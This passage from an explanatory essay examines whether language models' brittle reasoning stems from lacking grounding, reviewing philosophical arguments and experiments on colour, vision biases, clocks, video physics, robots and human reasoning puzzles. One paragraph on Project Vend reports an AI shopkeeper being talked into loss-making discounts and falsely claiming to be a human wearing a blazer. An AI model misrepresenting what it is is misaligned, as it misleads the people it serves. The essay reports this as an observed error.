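where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. Each pair (e, i) in M links an expression to an intent it can convey, and to understand an expression is to work out i from e. "Open the window!" is about a window, which is outside language. Their argument is then short:

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
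2. A language model's training data contains only expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't carry enough information to learn the link.
4. So a language model can't learn meaning.

Critics dispute step 3 most. Bender and Koller support it with the example of a model trained on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without ever seeing a program run. They say it couldn't work out what a new program does. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller grant that a learner able to recognise and interpret these tests could in principle learn what Java means from them, but they count the tests as partial grounding. This is a large concession, because ordinary text is also full of passages that describe a situation and then report what happened, and it isn't obvious why unit tests should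 count as grounding if these passages don't.

They also cite research on children. Dutch children who watched German television didn't learn German from it, and babies in an English-speaking environment picked up Mandarin speech sounds from a person in the room but not from a recording. These findings show that children need interaction to learn a language, but not that every learner does. A language model can train on billions of pages of text, far more than any child has read.

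The story also predicts that a system trained only on text will reveal its lack of understanding when somebody asks for practical help with something new. This looked right in 2019. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" By 2023, language models often gave plausible answers to such questions, and current chatbots answer them easily.

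This success doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because developers also train current chatbots on human ratings and often on images, and Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from such additional information. But the success does weaken one of their supporting arguments, that an octopus which hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. The Othello model learned only from lists of moves and still chose legal moves in games it had never seen.

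### Borrowing reference from other people

The most detailed reply comes from the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They argue that people use "grounding" for five different things:

| Kind of grounding | What the word "mug" connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Actual mugs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored impressions of how mugs look and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "cup" and "handle" |
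| Communicative | An understanding between two speakers about which mug they mean |
| Epistemic | An entry in a store of facts |

Only referential grounding connects a system's representations to things outside the system. A stored image of a mug is also inside the system, and something still has to make it represent mugs. On this view, Harnad's solution is incomplete because it connects words to sensory impressions but doesn't explain what connects those impressions to the world.

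Drawing on standard theories of mental representation, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, because selection or learning kept it for that reason. This function makes mistakes possible. Smoke has no such function, so smoke without fire is not an error. But some brain cells evolved to detect edges, and one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

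They argue that language models can meet the information condition through the people who wrote the training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their word "uranium" still refers to it because they learned the word from others whose knowledge goes back to the substance itself. A language model would acquire the word's reference from people in the same way.

They mainly propose that the function comes from training on human feedback. Raters compare a model's answers and often prefer the true ones, so training keeps the internal states that help produce true answers. Whether an answer is true depends on the world as well as on language. They suggest more tentatively that next-token prediction may be enough in narrow domains, as when the Othello model came to track the board.

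Cameras and bodies are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A text-only chatbot could pass the test, and an image model could fail it if its training never rewards it for representing the world accurately.

The strongest objection comes from Cojocariu (2026), who points out in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* that theories of this kind were built for animals. A frog that snaps at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, so the environment selects for frogs that detect flies. A language model's training instead rewards what human raters approve of, so in Cojocariu's view any link to the world belongs to the raters, and the model has it only through them.

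The two cases do differ, because training will reinforce a convincing falsehood if raters approve of it, whereas a frog cannot survive by eating shadows that look like prey. But the objection may rule out too much. A pupil who learns about uranium from a teacher's corrections is also selecting answers by someone else's approval, and few people would deny that the pupil's word refers to uranium. Cojocariu can answer that the pupil already had years of experience of other things. The dispute is then again about whether speakers need some direct contact with the world before they can borrow the reference of their other words from other people.

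When Coelho Mollo and Millière summarised the published version of their paper on a philosophy blog in 2026, a reader raised a different objection, that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they guide a machine successfully. If that kind of history is enough, even a thermostat might refer to temperature. The objection only partly weakens their view, because they don't claim that reference requires a mind. They say a system can have internal states about the world without understanding language or being conscious. Reference in this sense is therefore a modest achievement that reveals little about how well a system thinks.

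In one response to Harnad's challenge, described in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill hold that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice or prime numbers, and text is a good place to learn how such ideas relate. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to the mathematician Peano simply by belonging to a community that uses the name, and that language models may inherit reference in the same way. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) defends the weaker position that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language. In a 2022 survey of language processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

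### Does thinking need the senses?

Some critics go further than Harnad and conclude that language models can't think. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) sets out one version of their argument: genuine thought requires senses, which language models lack.

Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, rejects the premise that thought requires senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and has no mental images. It might start with simple sums and later prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, so Chalmers takes such a being to be possible unless someone finds a reason it isn't.

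One possible reason to think a system needs senses to know what its words refer to is that every concept is partly made of sensory experience. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Chalmers reads the psychological research as showing that some human concepts have a sensory basis and that mathematical ones probably don't. Even if all human concepts had a sensory basis, that wouldn't settle whether the concepts of other kinds of thinkers need one.

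Chalmers limits his argument to what is possible in principle and doesn't claim that any existing language model thinks. He also accepts that a being without senses would be seriously limited in what it could think about. If he is right, missing senses should cause the most trouble with concepts like "red" and the least with concepts like "two". The failures of language models don't fit this pattern neatly, since they include errors in sums and ciphers as well as errors about cars and tyres.

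### How much of the world's structure is in text

Researchers can measure how much a model learns from text about things it has never perceived, without settling whether text alone can connect its words to those things. Colour is a good test case because the similarities between colours are well understood. Red, for example, is closer to orange than to green.

Researchers usually measure how similar a model's vectors are for each pair of colour words, then how similar the colours themselves are, using a colour space designed so that distances match the differences people see. If pairs with more similar vectors also tend to name more similar colours, the model has picked up some of the structure of colour.

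Mostafa Abdou and colleagues did this in 2021 with models trained only on text and found a significant match, which was closer for warm colours such as red and yellow than for cool ones such as blue and green. The next year, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their RGB codes, such as [255, 0, 0] for red, and asked for the codes of other colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that GPT-3 did well. It could also learn words such as "left" and "north" in a small grid made of text characters after seeing only some of the directions, even when the experimenters had rotated the grid.

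These experiments show that text contains a good deal of information about colour and space, but not that the model's words refer to colours, because the same structure can fit many different things. If a model's vectors put A close to B and both far from C, the three could be red, orange and green, or Leeds, Bradford and London. Adding more words rules out more alternatives, but mathematicians and philosophers have known since the 1920s that anyone free to choose the relations can always find another set of objects that fits. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore treat matching structure as helpful to reference but not enough for it.

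In practice, though, structure narrows the options a lot. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews experiments that match words to pictures without any labelled examples. Schnaus and colleagues looked for the pairing of words with image categories that best aligned a language model's pattern of similarities with an image model's. Ten categories have 10! = 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the best pairing was sometimes entirely correct. A faster method classified pictures in a standard ten-category test correctly 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

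Knowing a few pairs in advance helps further. Aho and colleagues simulated a child who already knows some words and has to match two new words to two new pictures. The simulation was right about 80% of the time with about 21 known words and about 90% of the time with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. As in Harnad's zebra example, a small starting vocabulary linked to the world lets a learner work out much of the rest.

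Bender and Koller had described a very similar task as impossible. They imagined a model trained on English text and a separate set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and said the text would contain no information about which things in the photographs the words refer to. The matching experiments are much easier than their task, which was to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. But the experiments suggest that the text does contain some of this information, and Bender and Koller's argument requires that it contain none.

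Researchers have not settled why the patterns match. Some think that text and image models are converging on the true structure of reality. Ramidi and Scharp think this conclusion is unjustified. They say the match may instead come from the methods used to build the models, or from all the data coming from people on Earth. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, so both kinds of data may reflect human interests.

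### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth have also learned about colour without seeing it. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested what 20 blind people knew about how animals look, and compared their answers with those of sighted people. The participants ranked animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour.

Blind and sighted people largely agreed about everything except colour. This was surprising, because sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known colour best. Their answers suggested that they instead worked out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, a bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, but it flies, so it is probably shaped like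 a bird. This works well for shape and texture but badly for colour, since animals of the same kind can have very different colours.

In a later study (2021), Kim, Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people about the colours of objects. Blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red, but the two groups understood equally well how colour works. Both expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars. They also gave similar explanations, and made similar predictions about invented objects. John Locke and other philosophers had expected the reverse, that blind people could memorise facts about colour without understanding it.

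Molly Lewis, Martin Zettersten and Gary Lupyan replied to the 2019 study by pointing out that patterns of word use also contain information about how animals look. A listener could pick this up without hearing the animal described directly. If they are right, blind people and language models may both be learning partly from these patterns.

The comparison is limited because people born blind have other senses and a body. They have touched fur and felt the shape of a banana, and they can ask questions about whatever puzzles them. Their knowledge of colour shows that sight isn't necessary for understanding how colour behaves, but no human case could show that a learner could manage with no senses at all. Helen Keller, whom people sometimes mention in this debate, could touch, taste and smell, and she wasn't born deaf or blind. Chalmers knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth and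 thinks such a person would very likely never learn to think.

### Where models and people rate words differently

If text carries some kinds of knowledge better than others, models should resemble people more on some features of a concept than on others. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* by comparing ratings of 4,442 words by people and by language models. The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 raters and the other with 3,500.

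Some scales measured qualities that have little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a word is or how strong an emotion it arouses. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. A third group measured how much people act on it with the mouth, hands, feet, head or torso. The models answered questions on the same kinds of scales.

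Models and people agreed most on the non-sensory scales, less on the sensory ones, and least on those about movement. People often write about whether they like flowers, but seldom about how their arms move when they pick them. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on vision-related scales. This is what the grounding argument would predict, and it is among the best evidence that text leaves something out.

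The study is limited as evidence about reasoning. Its models are from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More importantly, its scales require an unusual kind of self-observation, and a model can predict people's answers poorly while knowing the facts that matter in practice. A model might misjudge how strongly people associate a sofa with the torso but still know that one person can't carry a sofa home, as models usually did on the hidden-constraint questions.

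Du and colleagues, whose work Ramidi and Scharp also review, found closer agreement between models and people. They collected 4.7 million judgments from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and a Google model that could process images. For each judgment, the person or model picked the odd one out from a group of objects, drawn from a set of 1,854. The features that explained the models' choices were much like those that explained people's, including whether something is an animal and whether it has a fine-grained pattern. So models can sort objects in a human way even though they are worse at reporting how people experience them.

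### Meaning and reasoning are separate questions

Knowing whether a model means anything by its words wouldn't settle whether it reasons badly because it lacks grounding.

A system can reason correctly without grounding, and grounding doesn't prevent mistakes. A program that checks mathematical proofs manipulates symbols purely by their shape, as in Harnad's definition, and nobody thinks it knows what a prime number is. Yet it checks proofs more reliably than any mathematician. People know what cars are and have usually been in one, but more than a quarter of those Opper asked about the car wash chose to walk.

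The theories of reference don't explain the models' mistakes either. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a chatbot trained on human feedback can refer to cars, yet it may still recommend walking to the car wash. On Cojocariu's view, no language model refers to anything, including the models that chose to drive every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always failing to usually succeeding when Jo changed the prompt, which gave the model no new contact with cars. Cojocariu also holds that no test conducted in language can distinguish grounding from a sufficiently powerful command of language. If so, wrong answers to written questions can't be evidence that grounding is missing.

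Some recent papers nevertheless move from one question to the other. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that language models have patterns of words but no facts, and that they make things up because they share no stable picture of the situation with the user. His example is that a language model can recite the rules of chess but can't complete a game without breaking them. The Othello model counts against the general claim, because it formed a picture of the board and used it. Worden is more convincing when he says that a chatbot can lose track of what it and the user have established. But that is a failure to retain information, which could happen to a system with or without senses.

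Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, separate the questions more carefully, at least at first. They argue that reasoning models do reason, by imitating how people think out loud, and can do so without understanding. They then blame the brittleness of this reasoning on a lack of grounding and common sense. To explain this link, they draw on Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argue that a system without experience can't form expectations about causes. Such a system would confuse two situations that look alike but work differently.

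This describes how missing grounding could produce errors, and it fits the car wash example, which looks like any other short errand. However, Bhatia's puzzle model made a similar mistake on almost finished boards, which didn't require experience of the physical world. So confusing cases that look alike doesn't by itself show that a model lacks grounding.

A lack of grounding could still make mistakes more common overall, even if it doesn't explain any single mistake. It would matter most for subjects that text describes only sparsely, which seems to be true of bodily movement. Testing this would require comparing systems that differ in their contact with the world but in little else.

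## Do images, bodies and practice in the world help?

If the grounding explanation is right, models should become less brittle as they learn from pictures, then video, then acting in the world. Developers have now built all three kinds of system, so researchers can test this.

The car wash results give some reason to doubt that training on images helps. GPT-5.4 takes pictures as input, but it chose correctly only 47% of the time when an object had to be at the destination. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how the same model would have done without training on images.

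### How a language model receives a picture

A language model works on vectors, so a picture must first become a set of vectors. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts the picture into small squares and computes a vector for each. A picture 384 pixels wide and high, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, gives 27 × 27 = 729 squares. Another component, the projection, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The model then processes the squares and the words of the question as one sequence and predicts the next token as usual.

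Some developers train the language model on text alone and attach the encoder afterwards. Others mix text and images from the start. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) points out that either kind of model may carry over strong expectations from text, which contains many facts about how things look, such as that chickens have two legs. Ordinary photographs do little to correct a model that relies on such facts. Almost every dog in a photograph has four legs, so a model that answers from memory without using the image is almost never wrong.

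### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

To test whether models count what is in a picture or rely on what they remember, Vo and colleagues used an image generator to add one leg to each of 91 animals, producing 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They asked five leading models of early 2025 how many legs each animal had. The models were right 2% of the time, and 94% of the time they gave the usual number, two for a bird or four for a mammal. The same models made no mistakes on a set of unaltered pictures.

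People who saw each altered picture for two seconds were right 94% of the time. With only a fifth of a second, they were right half the time, and about a third of their answers gave the usual number. People also rely on what they expect to see when they have very little time to look, but a second or two is enough to correct most of their mistakes.

The models also did badly on altered logos, flags and game boards. Their average accuracy over seven tasks was 17%, which overstates their performance because one task asked yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50%. The average for the other six was 11%. GPT-5, which Vo and colleagues added later, counted the pieces on altered chessboards correctly 85% of the time but the legs on altered animals only 5% of the time.

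The models' expectations clearly contribute to these errors. Removing the backgrounds that made the subjects easy to recognise raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture instead lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points. The name gives no information about how many stripes this particular shoe has, so it probably lowered accuracy by strengthening the model's association of Adidas with three stripes.

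It is harder to tell whether the models detect the extra leg but don't use that information in their answers. Vo and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model, with the same kind of probe that other researchers used on the car wash question. The probe distinguished five-legged from four-legged mammals 95% of the time from the encoder's output and 89% of the time from the last layer of the language model. The complete model was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it nearly always answered "four".

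The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides this with memorised knowledge. That would make the failure similar to the car wash mistake, in which the models had the fact but didn't use it. However, the images of five-legged animals had been through an extra round of editing, so the probe may have detected traces of the editing as well as the leg.

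Plain drawings of four or five rectangles avoid this problem because there is no well-known number of rectangles for the model to recall. The probe was 99% accurate on these drawings, but the complete model was right only 66% of the time. The model therefore has trouble turning the encoder's information into a count even when no prior expectation interferes.

In another experiment that supports the same point, researchers showed two models a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, and added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs.

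| Model and prompt | Right number | Usual number | Another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 0.2% | 97.2% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, examples and hint | 8.3% | 13.0% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4.1, plain question | 9.5% | 79.7% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4.1, examples and hint | 60.8% | 30.4% | 8.8% |

OpenAI's o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number, but it then gave other wrong numbers. If the expectation had simply been overriding a correct count, removing it should have helped much more. GPT-4.1 improved a great deal, but its 61% overstates how well it read the images. Every altered mammal had five legs, like the one in the example, so a model could get most of these questions right by answering "five" without counting.

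### Telling the time

Reading analogue clocks is another task that people learn in childhood but models do poorly. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) cites results from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026. On a test called ClockBench, the best model, GPT-5.4 High, read 50.6% of clocks correctly, compared with 90.1% for people.

According to IPTC (2026), a research centre at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, reading an analogue clock involves finding the hands, judging which way they point and converting the directions into a time. The conversion requires reading the two hands together. At 3:50 the hour hand is almost at the 4, so a reader who takes the nearest numeral as the hour gets 4:50.

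The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the median error in ClockBench's 2025 results was three minutes for people and one hour for the best model. The weakest models missed by about three hours, which is no better than guessing, because a random guess on a 12-hour dial is equally likely to be off by anything from zero to six hours.

Accuracy also varied with the clock's design. Models read only 3.2% of clocks with Roman numerals correctly, but 23.6% of clocks with only an hour hand, for which the test allowed larger errors. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, a blog post by synthsentience, suggests one reason for the difficulty. In the blogger's own tests, mostly of Claude models, the models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels. They often failed when it stopped short, as hour hands usually do, and they had to extend the line themselves. This is a single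 informal source, but the fault it describes is in judging directions, which knowing more about clocks wouldn't fix.

The top score for reading clocks nearly quadrupled within about a year, from about 13% in the 2025 results. The newer models had no bodies and no experience of relying on clocks in daily life.

### Thinking longer about a picture

Extra reasoning often helps with text puzzles. On Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers on the exam.

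The likely reason is that the reasoning steps are text, which can correct a bad inference but can't give the model a closer look at the image. The model can consult the same image vectors again while it reasons, but it needs a tool for enlarging part of the picture to get more detailed ones. If it misjudges the direction of a clock hand at the start, correct arithmetic afterwards will still give the wrong time.

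Reasoning may even make models worse at reading clocks. In an older table from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL trained to reason read 14.4% of the clocks correctly, while the plain version read 39.4%. GPT-5 scored 11.1% in its high-reasoning setting and 32.8% in its chat version. The versions may differ in more than the amount of reasoning, so the comparison is weak evidence at best.

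Vo and colleagues tested o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 on their altered pictures. As the models' reasoning got longer, their accuracy on some of the questions rose to about 40% and then fell, while the share of answers giving the usual number kept falling. The longer reasoning may not have caused the drop in accuracy, since models may simply write more about pictures that are harder for them.

Giving models tools doesn't fully solve the problem. In ChatGPT, o4-mini could write code to crop and enlarge pictures, but it did so for only 30% of the questions. It answered 52% of those correctly, compared with 25% of all questions. Because the model chose when to use the tools, those questions may have been easier anyway. On questions about animal legs, it was right only 8% of the time even when it used the tools.

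In a newer test, Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), every model had tools and answered 161 questions about scientific images three times each. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score in November 2026, answering 103 questions (64%) correctly all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. More tool calls don't help if a model misreads the image the same way each time. Most people couldn't answer these questions either, so the test measures careful inspection more than common sense.

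### Surprise at impossible events

Video shows what happens when a ball rolls behind a screen, which a still picture can't, so a model that learns from video gets constant evidence about how objects behave. Psychologists already had a way to test this knowledge in infants, who can't answer questions. They show infants two events that differ only in whether they are physically possible. In one, the screen lifts and the ball is there, while in the other the ball has vanished. If infants look longer at the second event, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to still be there.

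For a video model, researchers replace looking time with prediction error. As *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains, they compute a surprise score for every frame, on the assumption that a model whose predictions capture real physics will be less surprised by possible videos than by impossible ones. One common version of the score is

sₜ = ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖,

where zₜ is the model's internal description of what frame t shows and ẑₜ is the description it had predicted. The model gets a pair of videos right if the impossible one produces more surprise, so guessing gives 50%. Matching the two videos closely matters, because an unusual colour or a sudden movement can also raise the score.

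The most encouraging result for the grounding explanation came from this kind of test. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), by Quentin Garrido and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested a model called V-JEPA. The model had learned without text, by filling in hidden parts of ordinary videos. It predicted an abstract description of each hidden part instead of its exact pixels. On IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes, it picked out the physically impossible video about 98% of the time. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that could watch video, scored much closer to chance. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on only a week of unique video did better than guessing.

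Nobody programmed V-JEPA with the rule that objects continue to exist when hidden, so it must have learned something like it from video. The comparison also shows that video alone isn't enough, because the pixel-predicting models were trained on video too.

Video models do much worse on harder scenes. *IntPhys 2* (2025) tests four principles: objects don't vanish, don't change into something else, don't jump from place to place and don't pass through each other. Its videos have moving shadows, changing light, natural obstacles and sometimes a moving camera. People were almost perfect, while most models scored around 50%. The principles are much the same as in the simpler test, so this is a familiar kind of brittleness, in which a change of setting that shouldn't matter removes most of the models' success.

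People also misjudge physical events. In the original *IntPhys* (2018), 540 people judged whether videos showed something impossible. Like the models of the time, they made more mistakes when the impossible event happened behind an obstacle. They had particular trouble noticing that an object had changed speed while hidden. The researchers attributed the mistakes to limited attention, since the participants presumably knew how objects move.

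### What a scene implies

Models from late 2026 still do much worse than people at working out what a picture or video implies. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) presents 522 open-ended questions about 288 images and 234 video clips. Elorian, an AI company, wrote the questions with Scale AI. One photograph shows horses pulling ploughs, and the question is whether the chains are carrying the weight of the plough. The chains are taut, so they are carrying it. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered in all three attempts that the chains hung slack.

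| Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.1% | 53.6% | 46.6% | 44.6% | 31.2% |
| About images | 94.1% | 55.6% | 45.5% | 51.3% | 31.8% |
| About video | 91.9% | 51.1% | 47.9% | 36.5% | 30.5% |
| Time and cause | 97.0% | 58.2% | 55.2% | 44.0% | 38.1% |
| Physical and spatial | 94.9% | 53.6% | 45.8% | 44.9% | 28.6% |
| Social | 89.1% | 46.1% | 36.4% | 34.8% | 22.4% |
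| Context | 89.2% | 55.6% | 47.4% | 55.6% | 36.3% |

GPT-6 Astra trails people by similar margins on different kinds of questions about what a scene leaves unsaid: 41 points on physical and spatial questions, 43 on social ones and 39 on questions about what came before or after. If a lack of physical experience were the main problem, the gap should be noticeably larger on the physical and spatial questions.

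Some of the gap may come from the marking. An answer counts only if it meets every point listed by the question's writer. In one question about a painted landscape, the correct answer is that a traveller entered from the bottom edge of the frame, and three models were marked wrong for answering "the lower-left side". Elorian also builds models, so it has an interest in showing that existing ones see poorly. But strict marking is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap if people were marked the same way, and the answer about the chains is plainly wrong. The models are also improving fast: GPT-6.1 Sol scored 15 points higher than GPT-6 Sol.

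### Steering a robot

When a model controls a robot, its choices change what it sees next, which no collection of videos allows. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, tested how well language models direct a robot.

In many current robots, a language model decides what to do, and a separate model turns each decision into movements. Butter-Bench tests only the language model, so a low score can't be due to a clumsy gripper. The tasks measure what the researchers call practical intelligence, the ability to cope with the messiness of the physical world.

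The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models had most trouble with planning a series of movements through space and with understanding the people around them. The grounding explanation fits the trouble with movement well and the trouble with people less directly, although supporters of the explanation could argue that people learn to understand others by living among them.

Sharrock and colleagues also tested models with extra training in embodied reasoning, meaning reasoning about physical space and action, but their scores didn't improve. If models were held back by a lack of physical experience, we would expect the training to help somewhat. But it may have been too little, or too unlike real practice, to replace years of moving around. ClockBench includes one such model, Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, which read 15% of the clocks correctly. Google's general models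 Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11.1% and 18.9%, so robotics training gave it no obvious advantage in reading clocks.

Butter-Bench's results are from October 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so the best models would probably score above 40% now. The finding about extra training may remain true for longer.

### Running a shop

Some practical work depends less on seeing and moving than on handling money, stock and customers. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment they called Project Vend. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had to choose stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

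Claude lost money. Anthropic reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for much less than they had cost. A shopkeeper needs to know that each sale should bring in more than the item cost, and that customers who argue for a discount are looking after their own interests. Claude could surely have explained both points if asked.

Claudius also charged three dollars for a Coke Zero, although employees could take the same drink free from a nearby fridge. It kept the price even after a customer pointed this out. Claudius didn't apply the fact that people don't pay for what they can get free nearby. Like the car wash question, this case involves a simple physical fact, the location of the other fridge, but Claudius had been told that fact and still didn't draw the conclusion.

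The strangest error was a claim to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Every chatbot's training text contains the fact that software doesn't wear clothes. Nobody has established the cause of the error, but because people wrote that text, a long conversation about deliveries and meetings may have made the kind of reply a person would give the most likely continuation.

For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs made several changes, including to the underlying model. Because Claudius had priced so naively, they also added an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash to set goals and approve the shopkeeper's plans. The Decoder reports that the shop then became profitable and weeks of losses largely stopped, but that the AI agents still had serious flaws when working on their own. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had grown into AI-run stores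 and cafes by June 2026.

This improvement came from a newer model and a better-organised business, and because both changed together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. It doesn't show that practice in the world helped the model. Claudius's parameters didn't change as it sold snacks, and it could carry lessons from one day to the next only as written notes. A human shopkeeper who sold at a loss for a month would learn directly from the experience. Project Vend didn't test whether a model trained on the results of its own sales would do the same.

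### Receiving pictures and being grounded by them

The evidence counts against the simple version of the grounding explanation, that showing models the world should fix their failures. Models that take images as input still miscount legs, misread clocks and misjudge chains, and extra training on embodied reasoning didn't help on Butter-Bench.

A model can take in images without being grounded by them. When it looks at a picture of a five-legged dog and says the dog has four legs, its answer depends on what it remembers about dogs in general and hardly at all on the dog in the picture. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise held that taking in images isn't enough to make a model's words refer to things.

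Models trained to point provide some evidence for this version. Moondream-2B answers a counting question by listing the coordinates of each object it finds, and Vo and colleagues took the length of the list as its count. It counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 74% of the time, far more often than the vastly larger GPT-5. Molmo-72B can also point but doesn't always, and it was right about 90% of the time when it did. Making the answer depend on locations in the picture helped more than model size or reasoning did.

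The benefit was narrow, however. Moondream-2B correctly answered none of the questions about odd cells in a patterned grid and only 17% of those about altered logos. V-JEPA's success may also have been narrow, since most video models did poorly on more realistic scenes. A tighter link to the input seems to remove particular mistakes without producing general common sense.

Supporters of the careful version also need to say in advance which kinds of training count as grounding. If they decide afterwards that every model that fails wasn't properly grounded, no result could count against their claim. The cleanest test would be to train two models on the same text, give only one of them images or video as well, and ask both the same written questions, including twins like the gift card errand. The tests described here compare models that differ in many other ways, so they can't show how much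 the images contributed.

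## Do people make the same mistakes?

If models fail on easy questions because they lack experience of the world, people should mostly get such questions right. Psychologists have collected exceptions since at least the 1940s. Many are short puzzles that most adults know enough to solve but get wrong.

### Four cards and a rule

Peter Wason devised the best-known of these puzzles, the selection task, in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Which cards do you have to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other"?

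The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the 4 could break it. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) reports that only five of the first 128 students Wason tested got this right. Another 46% chose A and 4, and 33% chose only A. Some people insisted that the 7 was unnecessary even after they had turned it over and found an A. Among 2,643 pupils aged 16 to 18 in Luxembourg, 14% solved an abstract version and 29% solved one about letters and stamps.

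People do far better when the cards stand for drinkers in a bar. The rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, and the cards show "beer", "cola", "25" and "16". Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. According to the magazine Nautilus, 75% of participants solved a similar version in a 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox. Language Log's *The Wason selection test* describes classroom demonstrations in which every student solved a version like this.

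Familiarity may explain part of the improvement. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* reports that rules about travel and postage helped British participants in the early 1970s, but that Griggs and Cox couldn't reproduce this with Americans. The drinking version also changes the task from finding out whether a rule is true to accepting the rule and looking for people who break it.

Some psychologists doubt that the usual answer is a mistake. *From is to ought, and back* discusses the work of Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who read "if vowel, then even number" as meaning that a card with a vowel very likely has an even number. Suppose you want to know whether a rare mushroom makes people ill. Asking ill people what they ate, which is like turning over the 4, tells you more than asking healthy people, because hardly any healthy people have eaten the mushroom. So the reasoning behind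 choosing A and 4 can be useful in everyday life, but A and 4 is still the wrong answer if the rule covers only the four cards on the table.

### Believable conclusions

A syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion, is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. Many people call this one valid: "All students read. Some readers write essays. Therefore, some students write essays." They are much less likely to accept the same argument with "are professors" in place of "write essays". Both arguments are invalid, because the readers who write essays, or who are professors, might all be non-students.

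Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard studied this belief bias in 1983. Their participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time, according to *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022). The participants also rejected some valid arguments because the conclusion was unbelievable, though this effect was weaker.

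Belief bias and the improvement with the drinking rule are both content effects, changes in how well someone reasons caused by a problem's subject matter rather than its logical form.

### The same logic problems for models

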